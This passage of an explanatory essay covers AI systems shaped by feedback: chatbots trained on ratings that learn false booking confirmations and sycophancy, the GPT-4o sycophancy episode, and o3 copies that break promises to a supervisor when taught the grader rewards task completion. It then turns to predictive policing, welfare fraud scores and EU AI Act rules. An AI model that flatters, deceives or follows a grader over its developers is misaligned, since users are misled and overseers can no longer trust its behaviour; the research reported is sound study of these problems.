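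Filtering worked better, though not in every task. Another language model read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the chatbot learned from them. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned instead to steer people away from booking, which the filter often missed.

These experiments can't show how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that some of the set-up is unrealistic, including a booking tool that consistently fails, but they argue that their case requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies.

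Some evidence suggests that real people reward replies that may be bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated flattering, uncritical answers as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. People may rate emotional conversations more generously whatever the chatbot replies, so this doesn't prove that they were rewarding the harmful part, but a model trained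 on the ratings would learn from them either way.

### Competing for simulated audiences

People who post on social media compete for an audience, and El and Zou (2025) set up a version of that competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. In the version of the training shown here, the models learned from the message that most of the audience preferred and from the characters' reasons.

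El and Zou measured success by how often the trained model beat its earlier version, so a 50 per cent win rate means no gain. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o answer a fixed question about each message.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
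| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's abstract makes these results sound more dramatic. It reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and omits Llama's fall. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

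"Disinformation" is also defined narrowly here, as a message containing any figure that was missing from the source. A post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 would count, and so would one that added a correct figure from outside the source, but a false claim without a number would not.

Dishonesty was not the main reason the trained models won. Qwen's training added about three flagged posts per hundred. Even if each of those had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points it gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else in the writing, with the invented figures as a by-product. An operator that could detect invented figures could therefore forbid them without losing much audience.

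The harms also depended on who was judging. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But on average, disinformation in the election task didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result on 38 people, who made 925 choices between pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the figure for the simulated customers. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, even though each participant could make more than one, so the published P value overstates the certainty of the result. El and Zou did not test the posts or campaign statements on people. They note that real readers may know enough to punish an invented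 fact, which could weaken the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind happened in a working product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

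OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which ran the model on prepared questions, looked good, but none of the offline tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but managers decided to go by the offline and A/B results instead.

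The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on users' thumbs ratings, which the new signal had trained the model to earn. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good.

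It is uncertain how much of this was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version that lacked the new signal. The Meta experiment is better evidence of the effect of user feedback because only the weight on hearts differed. OpenAI's account also shows that a company can have the warning and overrule it because users' ratings are good.

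### Following the grader instead of the developer

Heart and thumbs-up ratings come from people, but much recent training uses automatic graders, such as software that checks whether a program runs. A model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it is aiming for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents claiming the reverse.

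Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the task only by using it. With the early version of o3, the copy taught that the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the copy taught that the grader wanted honesty. With the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

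Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model had merely become more responsive to documents by comparing conflicts that involved the grader with conflicts that didn't. The conflicts concerned harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the grader's influence grew, while conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership produced much smaller changes. A general increase in responsiveness to documents would have affected both kinds of conflict. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the growth was weak or uncertain on some of the tasks.

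The late version was more honest than the early one when the documents said honesty would be rewarded. A developer with a good grader might be pleased with such a model, but it becomes a problem when the grader is wrong or absent, or when the developer uses a similar grader to check whether the model is honest.

### From chatbots to feeds

Companies have since replaced the models in these experiments, and the percentages are not a reliable guide to their successors, but the underlying problem has persisted. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, which found internal signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Taking account of a grader is necessary for obeying it but is not the same thing.

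These results are harder to apply to a feed, because a recommender chooses among posts that other people wrote. It can promote a post with an invented death toll, but it can't make up the figure itself. A chatbot trained for approval is in some ways more like a poster who learns from likes, as in the experiments of Brady and colleagues. El and Zou's results are therefore more relevant to what posters might write, especially if they use language models, than to which posts a ranking would select.

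A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can press thumbs-down, which counts against similar answers, so training on these ratings tends to produce flattery. Ranking posts by replies can instead favour provocation, because an angry reply can raise a post's score.

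## Studies of systems that score people

A police force or welfare office learns mainly about the people it decides to check, so a score that guides those decisions also determines much of the data for its next version. Someone with a high risk score gets more checks, so more of their mistakes are found, and the longer record then seems to justify the score. A company, by comparison, can record a thumbs-down or angry reply from any user. Feed logs are incomplete in a similar way, but a reader loses little by missing a post.

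### An urn with two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback loop as drawing balls from an urn. Two districts share one police officer. The urn holds a ball for every crime on record, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The officer is unbiased and finds crime in each district at its true rate.

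Even so, the urn is a poor guide to where crime happens. If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and every level is equally likely if the urn started with one ball of each colour. If the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, so B should get about 52 per cent of the patrols, but it ends up with all of them.

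"Eventually" can mean a very long time. In this invented example, the police make 100 patrols a month and discover exactly the expected number of crimes. Each district starts with ten crimes on record. The table shows district B's share of the patrols.

| | Only last month's records count | All past records count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 year | 76% | 55% |
| After 2 years | 91% | 56% |
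| After 4 years | 99% | 58% |

If the software uses only last month's records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 every month. If it uses all records, the old ones dilute the new, and B would still have only about 65 per cent of the patrols after a century. For districts this similar, the danger depends heavily on how quickly the software discounts old records. Real systems such as PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen, give less weight to older crimes, and Ensign and colleagues trained PredPol on 180 days of records at a time.

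To make the urn simulation more realistic, they used estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. The urn started with 609 and 379 balls for the two districts, and each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. The first district should have had 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share rose to practically 100 per cent.

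Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where officers patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and records never expire, the first Oakland district in the model gets about 60 per cent of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. The extreme result therefore requires crimes that are discovered mainly through patrols, such as drug possession. Burglary is less of a concern because victims usually call the police.

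Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes from the data in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose B gets 90 of 100 patrols, which discover 9.9 crimes on average, while A gets ten patrols, which discover one. The police discard 90 per cent of B's crimes and 10 per cent of A's, leaving 0.99 and 0.9, a ratio of 11 to 10 that matches the true rates. A police force can do this without access to the vendor's code because it only filters the input data. When the researchers simulated PredPol, its patrol shares varied wildly between runs. With the filter, the shares varied around the correct value but were still very noisy.

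The filter discards most of the data, and it can't help a district that gets no patrols. It corrects only for how often officers visit, so if they search more people per visit in one district, the filtered records will still make that district look worse. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when recorded crime doesn't follow true crime, and that there is considerable evidence of skewed reporting.

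### Drug records from Oakland

The data for that run came from an earlier simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which fed Oakland's 2010 drug-crime records into PredPol's published algorithm. The paper compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, the records contained about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

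PredPol can reproduce racial bias in policing, even though its makers say that leaving race out of the data removes the possibility of civil rights violations. The program uses only the type, place and time of each crime, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* explains. Place is enough to carry the bias in a city where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods and police have made most of their drug arrests in some of them.

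Critics questioned whether a map of where drug users live is a fair guide to where drug crime happens. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked on the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that roughly 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group adds that the loop doesn't depend on the map, because if police find additional crime where the software sends them, it will send them there more often.

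The Oakland study's weak point is that Lum and Isaac simulated the extra discoveries, and no officer followed the algorithm's predictions. The Markup (2021) notes that few independent researchers have been able to study predictive policing software in use, because the companies haven't released their raw data. The Oakland study is good evidence that PredPol's algorithm would have reproduced the bias in the arrest records, but it doesn't show how much a working police force would have added to that bias.

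### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a fraud risk score, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The inputs included age, sex and marital status. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* lists hundreds of inputs, including address, mental health history and hobbies.

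Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model under freedom-of-information law. The city also handed over the training data by accident, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), which let the reporters rebuild the system and test it. They found that it discriminated by sex and ethnicity, giving higher scores to women and to people who spoke little Dutch.

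Only part of this was a latent pattern. Rotterdam had supplied sex and language skill as inputs, so it could have expected the model to use them. Ethnicity is a better example of a latent pattern, because language skill can act as a proxy for ethnicity even if nobody enters ethnicity as an input.

PS News (2023) reports that the city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, so the training data excluded people who had never been investigated. In one respect this is safer than the urn, which records only the crimes police find, because the city's data also include investigations that found nothing. Suppose a city checks 200 women and 100 men at random and finds fraud in 10 per cent of each group. It finds twice as many cases among women, but the rates are equal, so a well-built model should not score women higher.

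A model can become biased when inspectors check people for different reasons. Suppose inspectors check men at random but women only after a tip-off, and tip-offs are right 20 per cent of the time. The model will rate women as twice as risky, even if fraud is equally common among women and men. An office can guard against this by investigating some recipients at random every year and prioritising those cases in training.

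According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the reporters that the model amounted to "random guessing". Scores can be nearly random as predictors of fraud and still be consistently higher for certain groups. Those groups then face more investigations without the city catching more fraud.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, before the reporters published. According to an account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors backed by the government had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of the data risked producing biased results.

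### A fairer model, tested on live applications

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says the model used 15 criteria that the city considered non-sensitive and a method whose workings staff could inspect. Early tests still found bias against migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, counting some groups' records more heavily than others', and ran a pilot on live applications.

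The revised model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. A summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms that the pilot had some biases, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system as a result. The national register of algorithms gives September 2023 as the end date.

In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation based on several versions of the model and data from the pilot. According to the account published by the Pulitzer Center, the city had spent a great deal of time and money and followed emerging best practice, but found in its own pilot that the system was neither fair nor effective.

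Reweighting can even out a model's errors on past cases, but new applicants may differ from past ones. Some of the switch could also be due to chance if the pilot flagged only a few people in each group. Either way, testing the model only on old records would have missed the problem. The pilot is much weaker evidence that the city should leave the choice to caseworkers alone, since they may have biases of their own. Settling that would require comparing the model's choices with the caseworkers' on the same applications, then investigating every application.

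Sweden's social insurance agency has suspended a discriminatory risk model and has no current plan to resume using it, according to Computer Weekly. A public office can abandon a score like this more easily than a platform can abandon its ranking, because the office's income doesn't depend on the score.

### How platforms score their users

Platforms also score their users, mostly out of public view. The code that Twitter published in 2023 included a reputation score for each account, calculated with a version of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. An account scores highly if other high-scoring accounts interact with it. If a ranking favours accounts with high scores, they get more exposure, more people interact with them, and their scores rise further, much as the city in Maruyama's example grew around the first farmer on the plain.

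In 2018 Facebook confirmed that it was rating users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Some users reported stories as false merely because they disagreed with them, and Facebook wanted to know whose reports to believe. If fact-checkers confirmed someone's report, that person's later reports could count for more. The company denied having a single reputation score covering everything a user did.

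Little public evidence shows how either score affected the people scored. Facebook's rating affected how much weight the company gave to a complaint, a much milder consequence than a fraud investigation. Most users also did not know they had a score, so they could hardly have changed their behaviour to improve it. When Community Notes contributors knew how X would judge them, some apparently started voting for the side they expected to win.

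### China's lists and written rules

China's social credit system has no single national score for individuals, and much of it consists of blacklists and written rules. Many people believe that it gives every citizen one score based on everything they do. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*, a legal study, describes the plan that China announced in 2014 in similar terms, as a project to rate every citizen's behaviour with digital technologies and AI.

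The courts keep the best-known blacklist. It names people who have failed to obey a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt, and bars them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some local governments have tried points schemes. In the city of Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points, and officials added or deducted points according to a published list of good and bad conduct.

These rules can be harsh, and officials can apply them unfairly, but people wrote them. A clerk who adds a debtor to a list is applying a written rule, not a pattern found in millions of records, so there is much less room for patterns that nobody chose. A feedback loop is still possible, because a debtor who can't travel for work may find it harder to earn the money that would get them off the list.

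### What the European Union has banned

The Chinese plan inspired a ban on social scoring in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban is narrower than its name suggests. In February 2025 the Commission explained it in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

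1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. This treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

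Worse treatment includes an extra inspection, even if the person suffers no other harm. The score need not be the only reason for the treatment, but it has to play a sufficiently important part. The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

| People scored | Prohibited | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare recipients | Estimating fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms | Estimating it from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit |
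| Insurance customers | Pricing life insurance by unrelated spending data from a bank | Raising a car premium in proportion to recorded speeding |
| Borrowers | Refusing a housing loan because of unrelated personal characteristics | Scoring income, expenses and debts |
| Residents or users | Withdrawing benefits over late library books and too little volunteering | Profiling users for a platform's safety, with proportionate penalties |

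A model like Rotterdam's would be hard to defend under this test, since hobbies have no obvious connection to fraud. The city might reply that caseworkers collected the information while handling welfare claims, so it came from a related context. It would then have to show that singling people out on that basis was justified, because the guidelines place the burden of proof on those who supply or use the system.

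The test concerns where the data came from and how severe the consequences are, but it doesn't directly address the feedback loop. A welfare office could use only relevant data, such as past overpayments, and still check the same people every year because it had never checked anyone else. PredPol would mostly fall outside the test as well, because it scores places. The guidelines also allow police to score individuals if the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate, although a separate ban covers predictions that someone will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

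Other European law fills part of the gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes two data protection rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In one, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In the other, it held that people have a right to meaningful information about how such a score came about. That right would help with the first fault the auditors found in Rotterdam, where people didn't know whether the model had flagged them.

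Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement has been slow to start. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules took effect only on 2 August 2026, and member states had little practical experience on which to judge the prohibitions. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

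Denmark's regulator announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, including some in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). By early December, no European authority appeared to have announced a case about social scoring. The stricter duties for permitted but high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, won't apply until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

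### More deviance or more detection?

A longer record can mean that scrutiny made someone behave worse, or only that it caught more of what they would have done anyway. In the urn model, only detection can increase, because the true crime rates never change. Labelling theory predicts that some people will also come to behave as the label describes. The studies of Oakland, Rotterdam and Amsterdam can't separate these effects, because none measured how people's behaviour changed after they got a score.

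Official records are a particularly bad way to tell whether people with high scores break the rules more often. Suppose 100 welfare recipients have high scores and 100 similar recipients have low ones, and ten people in each group misreport their income. If inspectors check everyone with a high score and one in five of the others, they find ten cases in the first group and two in the second. The records then show five times as much misreporting in the first group, even though the true rates are the same.

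If the office checks everyone in both groups a year later, the result is much more informative. Ten cases in each group would mean the score had affected only detection. Fifteen among the high scorers and ten among the rest would suggest that the label or the extra checks had made people behave worse. Five among the high scorers and ten among the rest would suggest deterrence, which operators hope for.

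Comparing groups works only if they were alike at the start. But a model that predicts anything useful will give high scores to people who were already more likely to cheat. Researchers could compare people just above the cutoff for investigation with people just below it, since people whose scores differ by a point or two are otherwise similar. A better method is to assign extra checks at random among people with similar scores. For crime, victim surveys can provide a measure that doesn't depend on where the police go.

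Whether people learn of their score also matters. Rotterdam's welfare recipients couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, so the score itself could hardly have changed how they saw themselves, but being investigated repeatedly might have. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two in the Lighthouse investigation, had been investigated several times.

Chicago police used an algorithm to score individuals for their risk of involvement in violent crime. It put Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, on what the police called the Strategic Subject List. Oakland North reports that McDaniel found out when an officer came to his home and warned him not to commit further crimes. If police chose at random which people on such a list to visit, and watched all of them equally closely, researchers could estimate the warning's effect. Any later difference in offending between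 the visited and the unvisited would come from the visit rather than from the score or the surveillance.
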